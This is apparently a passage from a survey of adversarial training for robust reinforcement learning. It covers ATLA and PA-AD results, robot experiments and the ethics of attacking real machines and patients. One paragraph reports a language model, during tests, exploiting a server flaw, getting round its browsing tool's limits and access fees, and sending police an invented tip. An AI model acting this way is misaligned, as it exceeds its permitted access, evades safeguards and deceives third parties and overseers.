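Reinforcement learning results vary greatly between training runs, so the researchers trained 21 agents for each method and task. They ranked the agents by their lowest reward under random noise, the critic attack, the gradient attack and Robust Sarsa, and chose the median agent. They then attacked that agent in all six ways and reported the lowest average reward. In the table, the first number is the nominal reward and the second is the reward under the most damaging attack.

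| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| PPO with memory | 3,060 / 784 | 2,785 / 1,259 | 5,609 / −886 | 5,696 / −513 |
| PPO with smoothing | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 3,632 / 3,028 | 4,292 / 2,511 |
| Training on the critic attack | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 5,241 / 447 | 3,469 / −672 |
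| ATLA | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothing | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

ATLA with memory and smoothing had the highest worst-case score on every task. On Ant, it scored 3,765 points while plain PPO scored −872, meaning the PPO agent walked backwards. On Hopper, it scored 1,772 to PPO's 636.

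The live attacker accounts for only part of this improvement. On Ant, ATLA alone kept only 33 points, and adding memory raised this to 716. Smoothing without any attacker kept 2,511, so it accounts for most of the improvement on that robot. But on Walker2d, ATLA with memory already kept 3,219 points, and smoothing added just 20. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of readings, since small errors can enter Ant's network through 111 inputs and Walker2d's through only 17. Their comparison doesn't include an agent with memory and smoothing but no attacker, so it is uncertain how much the attacker contributed to the best results.

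Memory helped little without training under attack. PPO with memory still fell to −886 on Half Cheetah and −513 on Ant. This fits the theory, because an agent trained only on unaltered observations gains nothing by learning to check them against one another.

The full method reduced nominal reward by 6% on Ant, 13% on Half Cheetah and 14% on Walker2d, and raised it by 4% on Hopper. These losses are modest compared with those from smoothing alone, which cut nominal reward on Half Cheetah by about half. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues also tried increasing the smoothing penalty step by step without training against an attacker, but never matched ATLA's worst-case result. At the highest penalty, nominal reward fell to 1,436.

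Robustness also took a long time to appear. Zhang and colleagues saved the Ant agent at several points in its training and tested each saved version against the Robust Sarsa attack. After a fifth of the training, the agent earned 2,634 points without attacks but only 216 under attack. The score under attack rose to 1,903 after two fifths and 4,136 at the end. On Hopper, the score under attack was still only 1,089 after three fifths of the training.

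These numbers call for caution for two reasons. First, on three of the tasks, ATLA agents trained for 5 million steps and PPO agents for only 2 million, although Zhang and colleagues say that longer training did not help PPO under strong attacks. On Ant, both trained for 10 million. Second, the learned attackers faced only one agent per method and task, so we do not know how much the results under this attack would vary across the other 20 agents.

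### Why practice against weak attacks is not enough

Training on attacks predates ATLA. In 2018, Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents on attacks computed from the critic, which need no learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues also trained agents this way, and their results are the main evidence that training against a weak attacker gives little protection. The agents' reward under attack fell to −672 on Ant, hardly better than plain PPO. On Hopper and Walker2d, their worst results were below those of PPO agents trained without attacks.

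The Hopper agent had learned to resist the attack it trained against. Under the critic attack, it kept 2,681 of its 2,755 points, while a plain PPO agent kept 1,464. Under Robust Sarsa, it scored 1,219 points and plain PPO scored 794. But the learned attacker reduced its score to 291. An engineer who tested only with the older attacks would have concluded that the training worked.

Zhang and colleagues had got even worse results in 2020, when they attacked PPO agents through the critic during either half or all of the training steps. On Hopper, the agents earned 174 and 6 points without an attack, compared with 3,168 for ordinary training. On Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot with 376 readings, they earned 234 and 141, compared with 5,271. These agents had not learned the task at all. The 2021 agents trained on the critic attack did learn to run, so the failure was probably due to the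 particular set-up rather than to this kind of training in general.

The critic attack is poorly suited to PPO. PPO's critic estimates V, the value of a state, so the attack searches for a false observation that the critic would score as a bad state. But the robot is not in that state, and the action the policy would choose there may do no harm in the robot's true state. The experiments are therefore evidence against training with a poorly targeted attack. They do not show whether a well-targeted attack, computed without learning from the agent's failures, would protect the agent better.

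### A stronger attacker: PA-AD

The learned attacker has to choose a change for every reading, which is 17 numbers per step for Half Cheetah and 111 for Ant. For an image observation, it has to choose a change for every pixel. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) points out that a false reading matters only through the action it causes, and that there are usually far fewer actions than readings. Half Cheetah has six motors, and an Atari video game has at most 18 actions.

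Their attack, Policy Adversarial Actor Director (PA-AD), divides the work between two parts. The "director" is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning which action would hurt the agent most in the long run. The "actor" does no learning. It takes the director's target action â and uses the gradients of the agent's network to calculate the false reading that brings the agent closest to it:

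choose ô in B(o) to minimise ‖π(ô) − â‖

The agent acts on the falsified observation ô, and the director receives −r as its reward. For Half Cheetah, the director learns to choose six numbers instead of 17. Sun and colleagues proved that the best possible director, paired with an exact actor, produces the strongest attack within the budget.

Unlike the original learned attacker, this attack needs access to the agent's network. An outsider may not have that access, but an engineer who trains the agent does. Both attacks need attacked rollouts.

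In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, an agent with image input still scored 20 against the original learned attacker. PA-AD lowered its score to −21 with the same number of training steps and the same attack budget, which let it change each pixel by at most 0.0002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Sun and colleagues also used PA-AD as the attacker in ATLA's loop and called the result PA-ATLA. They compared it with plain PPO and with ATLA in its strongest form, with memory and smoothing:

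| Task | Training method | No attack | Original learned attacker | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | PPO | 3,167 | 636 | 160 |
| | ATLA | 3,291 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d | PPO | 4,472 | 1,086 | 804 |
| | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
| | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| Half Cheetah | PPO | 7,117 | −660 | −356 |
| | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
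| | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant | PPO | 5,687 | −872 | −2,580 |
| | ATLA | 5,359 | 3,765 | 220 |
| | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

PA-AD cut ATLA's score on Ant from 3,765 points, its best-known result, to 220. The original attacker had searched Ant's 111 readings poorly in both training and testing, so the agent had looked much safer than it was. PA-ATLA kept 2,986 points under the same attack, and when neither was attacked, it earned slightly more reward than ATLA on every task.

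Each agent did better than the other against the attacker it had trained with. Under the original learned attacker, ATLA was slightly ahead of PA-ATLA on all four robots, and on Hopper this older attack hurt PA-ATLA most. PA-ATLA still had the better result on every task when each agent faced whichever attacker hurt it more. This supports the general argument that training against a stronger attacker gives stronger protection, but it also means that the next improvement in attacks may hurt PA-ATLA as PA-AD hurt ATLA.

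### What researchers have built on them since 2025

Attacks have continued to improve. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes STAR, an attack on robot controllers that concentrates its false readings on selected states and steers the agent towards situations where it is vulnerable. STAR outperformed the earlier attacks it was compared with. Researchers have also adapted the two training methods to teams of agents. *SAJA* (2025) proposes a joint attack on the observations and actions of such teams, and tests it against defences that include ATLA and training on PA-AD. Its version of ATLA rewards the attacker for lowering the whole team's reward.

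Nakanishi and colleagues kept ATLA's objective but did not train the attacker separately. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's value function is the negative of the agent's. They can therefore derive the attacker from the agent's Q function, without extra rollouts to train it.

Two large comparisons from autumn 2026 give different impressions of how well the original methods hold up. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, retrained the agents without memory and tested each against 2,328 attackers: 1,296 versions of PA-AD, 600 of the original learned attacker and 432 of Robust Sarsa. They also kept smoothing separate from the other methods so that they could measure what each contributes. The table again gives nominal reward first and the lowest reward under attack second:

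| Training method | Hopper | Walker2d | Half Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 5,401 / 343 |
| PA-ATLA | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 4,294 / 1,934 |
| Smoothing only | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 4,903 / 3,796 |

ATLA agents lost most of their reward on all three robots. Smoothing, which needs no attacked rollouts, did better than both live-attacker methods on Hopper and Half Cheetah, but PA-ATLA was clearly ahead on Walker2d. Live attackers also slowed training. On Half Cheetah, ATLA took about twice as long as ordinary PPO, and PA-ATLA took almost four times as long.

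The test was harder than the one in 2021, but Andam and colleagues also trained every method for only 2 million steps, two fifths of the number originally used to train ATLA on these robots. ATLA's robustness tends to appear late in training, so stopping early may explain some of the shortfall.

Chen and colleagues kept the original training length and included memory and smoothing. They trained each method five times and tested the agents under many kinds of disturbance. ATLA with memory and smoothing ranked first against both false observations and altered actions, even though its attacker never alters actions, and they call it the strongest of the methods that learn by running the agent. However, they calculated their deliberate attacks from the current state, whereas Andam and colleagues trained new attackers against each agent, so a high score in this benchmark is weaker evidence about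 the worst case.

Chen and colleagues found that agents trained in simulators with randomly varied physical settings did better than ATLA agents under changed physics and delayed commands. When several disturbances occurred together, the ATLA agent lost more than half of its nominal score.

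## The case against collecting attacked data on real machines and people

All the training runs described so far took place in simulators, where software can reset a robot that falls over. Xiong and colleagues object to training this way on real machines. An attack lowers an agent's reward by provoking unsafe behaviour, such as flipping a four-legged robot or making a humanoid fall. To collect attacked rollouts on a physical robot, an engineer would have to cause such accidents deliberately throughout training.

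Xiong and colleagues write about damage to the robot rather than injuries to people. They base their argument on how attacks work and did not measure any damage, since all their experiments were simulated. Their results still suggest how quickly an attacked robot can fall. The simulated robot Humanoid earns about 5 points for every step it stays upright, and one second contains about 67 steps. Under four kinds of attack, their undefended policies earned between 396 and 585 points per run, so the robot fell within one to two seconds.

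Ordinary reinforcement learning also causes accidents. A robot running a policy with random weights falls over without any attacker. Yu, Kang and Zhang write in *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning* that even an agent that has already learned from recordings often gets much worse when it starts to learn on the live system, which they see as a safety problem for uses such as driving and therapy. But these accidents are a by-product of learning and become rarer as the agent improves. In adversarial training, the attacker is rewarded for causing accidents and gets better at it with practice.

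### Better attackers cause worse failures

Agents trained against weak attacks often failed under strong ones, so training a robust agent requires a strong attacker. On a real robot, a stronger attacker makes training more destructive. Zhang and colleagues' results for Hopper, a one-legged robot, show how much the choice of attack matters. Hopper earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second. A full run of 1,000 steps lasts 8 seconds. The table covers a policy trained with PPO and no attacker. The last column is an estimate that assumes the robot earns points at its usual rate until it falls.

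| Attack | Average reward | Standard deviation | Estimated time upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,167 | 521 | 8.0 seconds |
| Random noise | 2,101 | 793 | 5.3 seconds |
| Gradient attack on the policy | 1,410 | 655 | 3.6 seconds |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 238 | 2.0 seconds |
| Learned attacker | 636 | 9 | 1.6 seconds |

The robot stays up for longer than this if the attack also slows it down, but even a robot standing still would collect 636 points in just over 5 seconds. Under random noise, some runs went well and others badly, whereas the learned attacker's results had a standard deviation of only 9 points over 50 runs. This suggests that it brought the robot down at almost the same moment every time.

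The damage an attack can do has a limit. On Humanoid, one of Xiong and colleagues' policies scored 431 points under the simple gradient attack and 585 under the learned attacker. The simple attack already topples the robot in under two seconds, so a more sophisticated one can hardly do more damage.

Lost reward is also an imperfect measure of damage. A robot that freezes earns little reward but is unharmed, while one that runs well for seven seconds and then crashes at full speed earns a lot and may need repairs. Training an attacker only to lower reward ignores this difference in damage. An engineer could penalize the attacker for dangerous states, much as RACER does, but RACER needs a measure of risk chosen in advance, and a real machine can break in ways that nobody thought to include.

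ATLA's attacker also interferes from the first batch of training, long before the policy can withstand it. After a fifth of the training, Zhang and colleagues' Hopper agent earned 3,440 points without an attack, with a standard deviation of 11, so it had learned to hop without falling. Under the Robust Sarsa attack, the same agent earned 716, less than it would have earned by standing still for the full run, so it must have been falling early. After two fifths of the training, it earned 631 under attack.

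The falls continue even after the agent becomes good, because the attacker keeps learning too. The strongest attacker still cut the fully trained agent's reward by almost half.

### An estimate of robot hours and falls

Nobody seems to have run ATLA from start to finish on a physical robot, but its published settings allow a rough estimate of how long that would take. The agent and the attacker need 10 million steps in total. At Hopper's rate of 125 steps per second, that is 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours of running under attack.

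The number of falls depends on how long the robot stays up each time:

falls = steps × points per step ÷ points per run

The points per run come from the tests of the saved agents. The points per step are uncertain. A robot that hops at full speed until it falls earns about 3.44 per step, while one that merely stands earns 1. Assuming the lower rate gives longer runs and therefore fewer falls. Each fifth of the training contains 2 million steps, including the attacker's.

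| Part of the training | Points per run under attack | Falls at 1 point per step | Falls at 3.44 points per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 716 | 2,800 | 9,600 |
| Second fifth | 631 | 3,200 | 10,900 |
| Third fifth | 1,089 | not counted | 6,300 |
| Total | | 6,000 | 26,800 |

The lower estimate leaves out the third fifth of training because a robot that only stood still could not earn more than 1,000 points in a run. Both estimates leave out the last two fifths, when many runs probably lasted the full 8 seconds. This gives between 6,000 and 27,000 falls, or one every two to five seconds during the worst part of training. If a technician needs one minute to put the robot back on its foot, the resets alone take between 100 and 450 hours.

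The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- A real hopping robot learns as quickly as the simulated one and receives commands at the same rate.
- The attacks during training are about as damaging as the Robust Sarsa attack on the saved agents.
- Each saved agent represents the fifth of the training that led up to it.
- Every run that ends early is a fall, and the robot survives it well enough to continue.

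The last assumption is the least believable. A robot that fell several thousand times would need repairs, and a repaired robot may behave differently from the one the agent had been learning to control.

Some of these falls would have happened without an attacker. An untrained agent falls anyway, and after two fifths of its training this one earned only 1,161 points without attacks, so it had probably become unsteady for other reasons. An engineer could avoid many falls by training the agent without the attacker first and adding the attacker later.

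However, the estimate covers only one training run with settings that already work, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and first had to search for good attacker settings. Testing adds more attacked runs, because each of the 100 to 200 attackers trained against a single agent learned from runs in which it made the agent fail. Even 50 test runs against each of 100 finished attackers would total 5,000. An engineer who avoids live attacks during training therefore still faces much of the same problem when trying to get a trustworthy measure of worst-case return on the real machine.

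### Machines, bystanders and patients

For a robot alone in a laboratory, the harm from attacks is mainly financial. A harness can catch a falling robot, and in Hopper's case the agent would lose nothing, because the simulated runs also end as soon as the torso drops too low. Soft floors, spare parts and lower motor power help too. Xiong and colleagues are right that attacks can damage a robot, but a well-funded laboratory may decide that the data is worth the damage.

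A false position reading can send a mobile robot towards a wall or a bystander. Fences and emergency stops can protect people if the robot works in an enclosed space, but a robot cannot practise moving through a crowd in an area fenced off from people.

The objection is strongest when the environment is a person. With an automated insulin pump, for example, the patient's blood sugar is the state, the sensor reading is the observation and the dose is the action. Suppose one unit of insulin lowers this patient's blood sugar by 50 milligrams per decilitre, the pump aims for 100, and the attack budget allows an error of 50 in the reading. If the true level is 100 and the attacker reports 150, the pump delivers one unit and the level falls towards 50, which doctors regard as dangerously low. When the level reaches 50, the attacker reports 100, so the pump does nothing to correct it. Insulin also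 keeps working for several hours, so an attacker that plans ahead can trigger more doses before the first has taken full effect.

The amount of data is just as hard to justify. If the pump makes a decision every five minutes, 10 million steps add up to about 95 years of treatment under attack, or almost a year for each of 100 patients. A method designed for the task might need far less data, but collecting it would still mean deliberately putting patients in danger.

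Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024) write in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* that collecting new medical data by running the agent is dangerous and infeasible, because it means testing on humans. Yu and colleagues also write that letting an automated policy act directly in healthcare, driving or education can be dangerous, expensive or unethical. Both papers make the point in passing, as a reason to learn from recorded data, and neither offers evidence for it. "Infeasible" is also too strong, since manufacturers have tested automated insulin pumps in clinical trials. But the aim in those trials was to keep patients' blood sugar in a safe range, not to push it out as an attacker would.

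The rules on research with human subjects allow some deliberate harm. For example, researchers sometimes lower volunteers' blood sugar on purpose, under close supervision and with glucose at hand. In the United States, the Common Rule, which governs federally funded research on people, requires an ethics board to check that a study minimises risks and that its expected benefits justify those that remain. Researchers normally also need participants' informed consent. The Food and Drug Administration must also approve trials of medical devices that pose a significant risk.

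A short, supervised test of an insulin pump with falsified readings might pass such a review, but months of training against a learned attacker almost certainly would not, partly because of the danger and partly because the risk could be judged "unnecessary". If an agent can become equally robust by practising in a simulator or on attacked recordings, there is no good reason to expose patients to the attacker. The ethics of live attacks therefore depend on whether an agent can learn anything from them that it cannot learn more safely.

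Consent is harder to obtain on public roads. In Huang and colleagues' motorway task, the attacker controlled another car and learned to block the lane. On a real motorway, someone would have to drive that car, and everyone nearby would become part of the experiment without agreeing to it. California requires manufacturers to hold a permit to test autonomous vehicles on public roads, and a trained driver must be ready to take over unless the manufacturer has a separate permit for driverless tests.

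A test driver makes collecting attacked data less dangerous, but also makes the data less useful. A harness can catch a robot once it is clearly falling, but a driver has to take over while the car might still recover, so the data often won't show whether it would have. If the software counts every takeover as a failure, the agent will partly learn to avoid alarming the driver, and the attacker will learn to alarm the driver.

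Software agents can also affect outsiders without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes how its language model Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a token or fee to reach data, and used link shorteners to get past the limits of its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude sent an invented tip to the police, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. These incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, not adversarial training, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says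 Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. In more serious incidents that the company disclosed in July, a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Engineers who use adversarial training therefore need to check that a test environment is closed before they provoke failures in it.

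### Robots that trained against physical attackers

A real robot has trained against a physical attacker and apparently benefited from it, which is the best evidence against a blanket ban. A year before RARL, *Supervision via Competition* (Pinto, Davidson and Gupta, 2016) used an attacker to teach a two-armed Baxter robot to pick up objects. The robot's force sensor detected whether the gripper was holding something, but loose, unstable grasps also registered as successes, so an attacker that tried to dislodge the object gave the robot a stricter test.

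The agent was a neural network that took a camera image of the table as input and chose where to grip the object and at which of 18 angles. When a grasp succeeded, a second network, the attacker, chose how to break the grasp. In the first version of the attack, the same arm shook the object 25 millimetres back and forth, twice a second, and the attacker chose from 15 combinations of hand position and direction. In the second, the robot's other arm tried to snatch the object away, and the attacker chose from 36 grips.

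Training went as follows:

1. The grasping network learned from 40,000 earlier attempts without an attacker.
2. The robot picked up objects while the attacker shook them at random, and the software recorded which objects fell.
3. The attacker's network learned from these records to predict which shakes would succeed.
4. The grasping network learned to prefer grasps that the attacker was unlikely to break.
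5. The robot collected new grasps and new attacks with the updated networks, and both learned from the results.

In step 4, a failed grasp counted as 0 and a successful one as

1 − α × the attacker's highest predicted chance of breaking the grasp

where α sets the attacker's influence. With α = 0.5, a grasp that the attacker expected to break with a probability of 0.8 would count as 0.6, and one with a probability of 0.1 would count as 0.95. The network therefore learned to tell a firm grasp from a lucky one.

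In the shaking stage, the robot attempted about 9,000 grasps and succeeded in 2,400, and the attacker dislodged the object in 500 of those. The snatching stage added 2,000 attempts, 700 successful grasps and 200 successful snatches. In total, the attacks made the robot drop about 700 objects.

For comparison, the researchers trained another network on 56,000 grasps without an attacker. They tested each version on ten new objects, with ten attempts per object, in both a handicapped set-up with a weak grip and a smaller search of the image, and a full set-up with a strong grip, rubber fingertips and a wider search.

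| Training | Success in the handicapped set-up | Success in the full set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Without an attacker | 47% | 68% |
| With shaking | 58% | 80% |
| With shaking, then snatching | 65% | 82% |

The attacked data was also more useful per grasp. In the handicapped set-up, the first round of about 6,000 attacked examples raised the success rate to 52%, while 16,000 additional grasps without an attacker raised it only to 47%. This is a serious argument for using live attackers on real machines, because robot time is expensive and an attacker that finds weak points quickly could save a lot of it.

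The gain was uneven, however. In the full set-up, the network trained with both attacks did better than the ordinary one on five of the ten objects, equally well on four, and worse on a hand tool, where it succeeded six times instead of ten. Adding snatching produced two extra successes, both on a toy turtle. The difference between 68% and 82% is probably real, but its size is uncertain because each method had only 100 attempts.

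The final trials measured nominal performance rather than resistance to attack, because nobody shook or snatched the objects. Practice against an attacker made the robot better at grasping, but the trials didn't test how it would fare against a new attacker. The experiment also didn't involve false sensor readings.

Several features of the task limited the damage from failures. Baxter's gripper can press with 35 newtons, but the researchers reduced this to 7 while they collected attacked data, so that the attacker would succeed more often without being more violent. The training still helped when they restored the full force. The attacker could choose only from a short list of movements, with the speed and size of each shake fixed in advance. The agent had also learned to grasp before the attacks began, whereas ATLA's agent starts with random weights.

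Most importantly, a failure only meant that an object fell. An object at the arm's limit of 2.2 kilograms releases about 6.5 joules when it drops 30 centimetres. A 70-kilogram humanoid that falls over, lowering its centre of mass by 70 centimetres, releases about 480 joules, more than 70 times as much.

People can also play the attacker. In *Robot Learning via Human Adversarial Games*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2019) cite studies in which people, especially children, mistreated robots, and ask whether a robot could learn from such behaviour. They call their method a physical framework, but they tested it in a simulator. Twenty-five volunteers used a keyboard to pull objects out of the hand of a simulated Baxter robot, in any of six directions and with a fixed force. Each volunteer worked with one object for about ten minutes.

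Afterwards, the researchers tested the grasps with random pulls. Averaged over the five objects, the robot kept hold in 47% of attempts whether it had trained against people or a software attacker, and in 26% after training without an attacker. The people had an advantage on some objects, such as a stick that only came loose when someone pulled it lengthwise. But at least one person stopped using the pulls that were hard for the robot to resist and began to help it.

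In a further trial, one of the researchers attacked the robot for 200 attempts with all five objects in random positions. The robot then kept hold in 34% of attempts, compared with 22% after the same amount of training against software. A skilled human attacker may be worth having when training time is short, but this result comes from one person and one training run. In the main experiment, the software attacker did about as well as people did, so for most purposes there is little reason to put people within reach of a robot that is learning to resist them.

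Each grasp in these trials also involved only one decision. The robot grips, the attacker shakes, and the attempt is over. Walking, driving and dosing insulin require long chains of decisions, in which one mistake leads to a state the agent has never practised. Those later states are, in theory, the main reason to let an attacker interfere with a running agent, but on a real system they are also where the robot falls, the car leaves its lane or the patient's blood sugar drops too low.

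## The case for attacking the agent only in simulation

The most common way to avoid breaking machines is to let the attacker act only in a simulator. A simulated robot can fall thousands of times without damage, and engineers copy the policy to the real machine only after it has learned to withstand the attacks. In the RARL and ATLA experiments, agents were trained and tested only in simulators, so the results don't show whether the robustness survives on a real machine. Since 2024, several groups have tested this approach on real legged robots, with mostly encouraging results.

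### Thousands of robots at once

Simulators can run thousands of copies of a robot in parallel. All the copies follow the same policy, and the learning algorithm pools their experience. Maslennikov, Zaliaev and colleagues (2025), in *Robust RL Control for Bipedal Locomotion with Closed Kinematic Chains*, used 4,096 copies to train a small two-legged robot called TopA. Each copy takes 24 steps between updates, so every update draws on 98,304 steps. At TopA's 50 commands per second, that is about 33 minutes of walking. The full training took 3,000 updates, or 68 days of walking, and the attacker was active for 45 of those days. The hardware need not be expensive, since *PACE* (2026) describes training a four-legged robot in 4,096 parallel simulations on a workstation with one mid-range graphics card.

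Engineers usually prepare a policy for the real world with domain randomisation, drawing new physical settings at random during training. For TopA, the ground friction varied between 75% and 125% of its standard value, and the mass of each body part between 90% and 110%. The software also added random pushes and sensor errors. A policy that copes with all these versions of the robot may also cope with the real one. According to the review *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), domain randomisation and careful measurement of the real motors can make a policy robust enough to work on the robot without further training.

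Domain randomisation trains the agent for the highest average return over the random settings, whereas adversarial training trains it for the highest worst-case return. A disturbance that topples the robot once in a million runs hardly affects the average, but it determines the worst case. Such a disturbance can consist of small pushes that are individually harmless. Suppose a robot falls only if every sideways push goes to the left during the half second when it stands on its right legs. At 50 steps per second, that takes 25 pushes in a row. If the software picks left or right at random at each step, this happens once in about 34 million attempts. If the software holds each push for several seconds instead, long pushes to the left become common, but the direction rarely changes just as the robot shifts its weight. A learned attacker can time its pushes because it observes the robot.

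Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, measured how much this matters. They trained a simple walking policy for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, and had the simulated robot walk over flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. They then pushed its body with up to 100 newtons forwards or backwards and up to 100 newtons sideways, trying four kinds of random push:

- a constant force
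- a force that changed every two seconds
- the maximum force in a direction that changed every two seconds
- a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds

None of them made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, but a learned attacker with the same maximum force made it fall every time. Training with random forces of up to 100 newtons let the robot withstand stronger attacks, but a learned attacker limited to 100 newtons could still make it fall.

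People also struggled to find the weakness. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Three succeeded, and under their attacks the robot stayed up for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds. A learned attacker needed only 1.38 seconds, even though the researchers had limited it to five changes per second and withheld the joint readings. Human attackers were about as useful as software in the grasping experiment by Duan and colleagues, but toppling a walking robot with a sequence of pushes seems much harder than finding a good moment to pull on an object.

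### An attacker that tries to make the robot fall

The main target of the study was a much stronger policy, which the winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition for robots in caves and tunnels. It has a memory, scans the terrain ahead and rarely fails in the field. The attacker could interfere with it in three ways:

| Channel | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
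| Orientation estimate | The tilt and heading that the policy receives | 3 degrees in each direction |
| Velocity command | The speed and turning rate that the robot should follow | 0.5 metres per second; 0.5 radians per second |
| External force | Pushes on the feet, as in a stumble or slip | 15 newtons in each direction |

Shi and colleagues based these limits on experience with real robots. ANYmal's estimate of its orientation was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees, even on a flat indoor floor. The researchers left the joint sensors out of the attack because modern ones have negligible errors. The attacker could change each value by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds.

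Unlike the attackers in RARL and ATLA, this one did not receive the negative of the agent's reward. At each step it received

−1 if the robot was still up, plus bonuses for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors

The bonuses guide the attacker before it has caused its first fall. When the researchers removed some of them, the attacker still succeeded but needed 650 to 720 rounds of training instead of 240. When they used the negative of the agent's reward instead, the attacker never made the robot fall. The walking policy's reward includes many penalties, such as those for missing the target speed or using too much torque. A fall ends the run and stops these penalties, so an attacker trained only to lower the reward does better by keeping the robot upright and making it walk badly. The study is an example of the mismatch between lost reward and damage, and it suggests that some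 agents trained on the zero-sum objective may never have encountered the most important failures in training.

A further penalty keeps the attack smooth. Without it, the learned attacker switches abruptly between the largest positive and negative values, while real sensor errors drift. The penalty is proportional to

‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖Wₙ‖

where W₁ to Wₙ are the weights of the layers in the attacker's network and ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding into any one unit of a layer. This product limits how sharply the attack can respond to a change in what the attacker observes. With three layers of size 2, 3 and 1.5, for example, the product is 9, so a change of 0.01 in the inputs can change the attack by at most 0.09.

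Within these limits, the attacker could not topple the robot with sensor errors, commands or pushes alone, but it could with any two of them together. On stairs, it learned to turn the robot towards an edge before making it fall. Engineers who test each type of attack separately would have missed all these failures.

### Attacking, fine-tuning and attacking again

After training the attacker, Shi and colleagues resumed training the walking policy. They used the learned attacker with a probability of 5% and the usual random disturbances otherwise, because too many attacks can make a robot overcautious. They then trained a new attacker against the improved policy to look for remaining weaknesses.

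A simpler experiment shows why one round of fine-tuning may not be enough. A policy was first trained with random pushes that came mostly from the front and back. The first attacker learned to push the robot over from one side. After fine-tuning, the robot withstood those pushes, but a second attacker toppled it from the other side. A second round of fine-tuning made the robot more stable in both directions.

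In the test on the physical ANYmal, the researchers attacked only the orientation estimate and the velocity commands, since nobody can reproduce a precisely calculated force on a real foot. They used flat ground and stopped each attack just before the robot hit the floor. Both in the simulator and in reality, the robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2 degrees and lost its balance at 3 degrees. This agreement is the study's best evidence for attacking in simulation, because the simulator predicted both the loss of balance and roughly how large an error would cause it.

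The fine-tuned policy withstood newly trained attackers with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, again in both settings, even while an operator pushed the real robot. It also kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a mattress, where the original policy quickly lost it. Fine-tuning barely affected how accurately the robot followed the commanded speed, changing the average error by less than 0.01 metres per second on four kinds of simulated terrain.

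The attacker applied forces only in simulation, so the matching thresholds don't show how accurately the simulator predicts the effect of a push on a foot. The physical tests were also only demonstrations and did not measure a success rate. The researchers still had to attack a real robot to check the simulator's predictions, although a few supervised attacks do far less damage than training on one.

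### A humanoid and a small biped

In 2025, two groups adapted this method to two-legged robots, which fall more easily. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. Their attacker can falsify the robot's readings and its map of the ground, and alter its actions and motor torques. At each step, it also decides whether to attack at all, and every attack costs it a fixed amount λ:

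attacker's reward = reward for destabilising the robot − λ × b

where b is 1 if it attacks and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker therefore learns to save its attacks for vulnerable moments. On flat ground it left the robot alone, but it struck as the robot was about to climb a staircase. Constant attacks had a drawback, because the robot learned to move defensively all the time and performed worse when nobody attacked it. The value of λ needs tuning, however. Raising it from 0.001 to 0.1 improved the trained robot's performance, but raising it further to 10 left too few attacks to learn from.

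Training began with a policy that could already walk, then alternated between training the attacker and training the policy, as in RARL. In simulation, a policy trained with domain randomisation alone succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random disturbances but in none under the learned attacker. After adversarial training, the success rates were 97.4% under random disturbances and 95.7% under the learned attacker.

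Zhang, Cao and colleagues then put both policies on the real robot and let it attempt each of five terrains 20 times, without an attacker:

| Terrain | Domain randomisation | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

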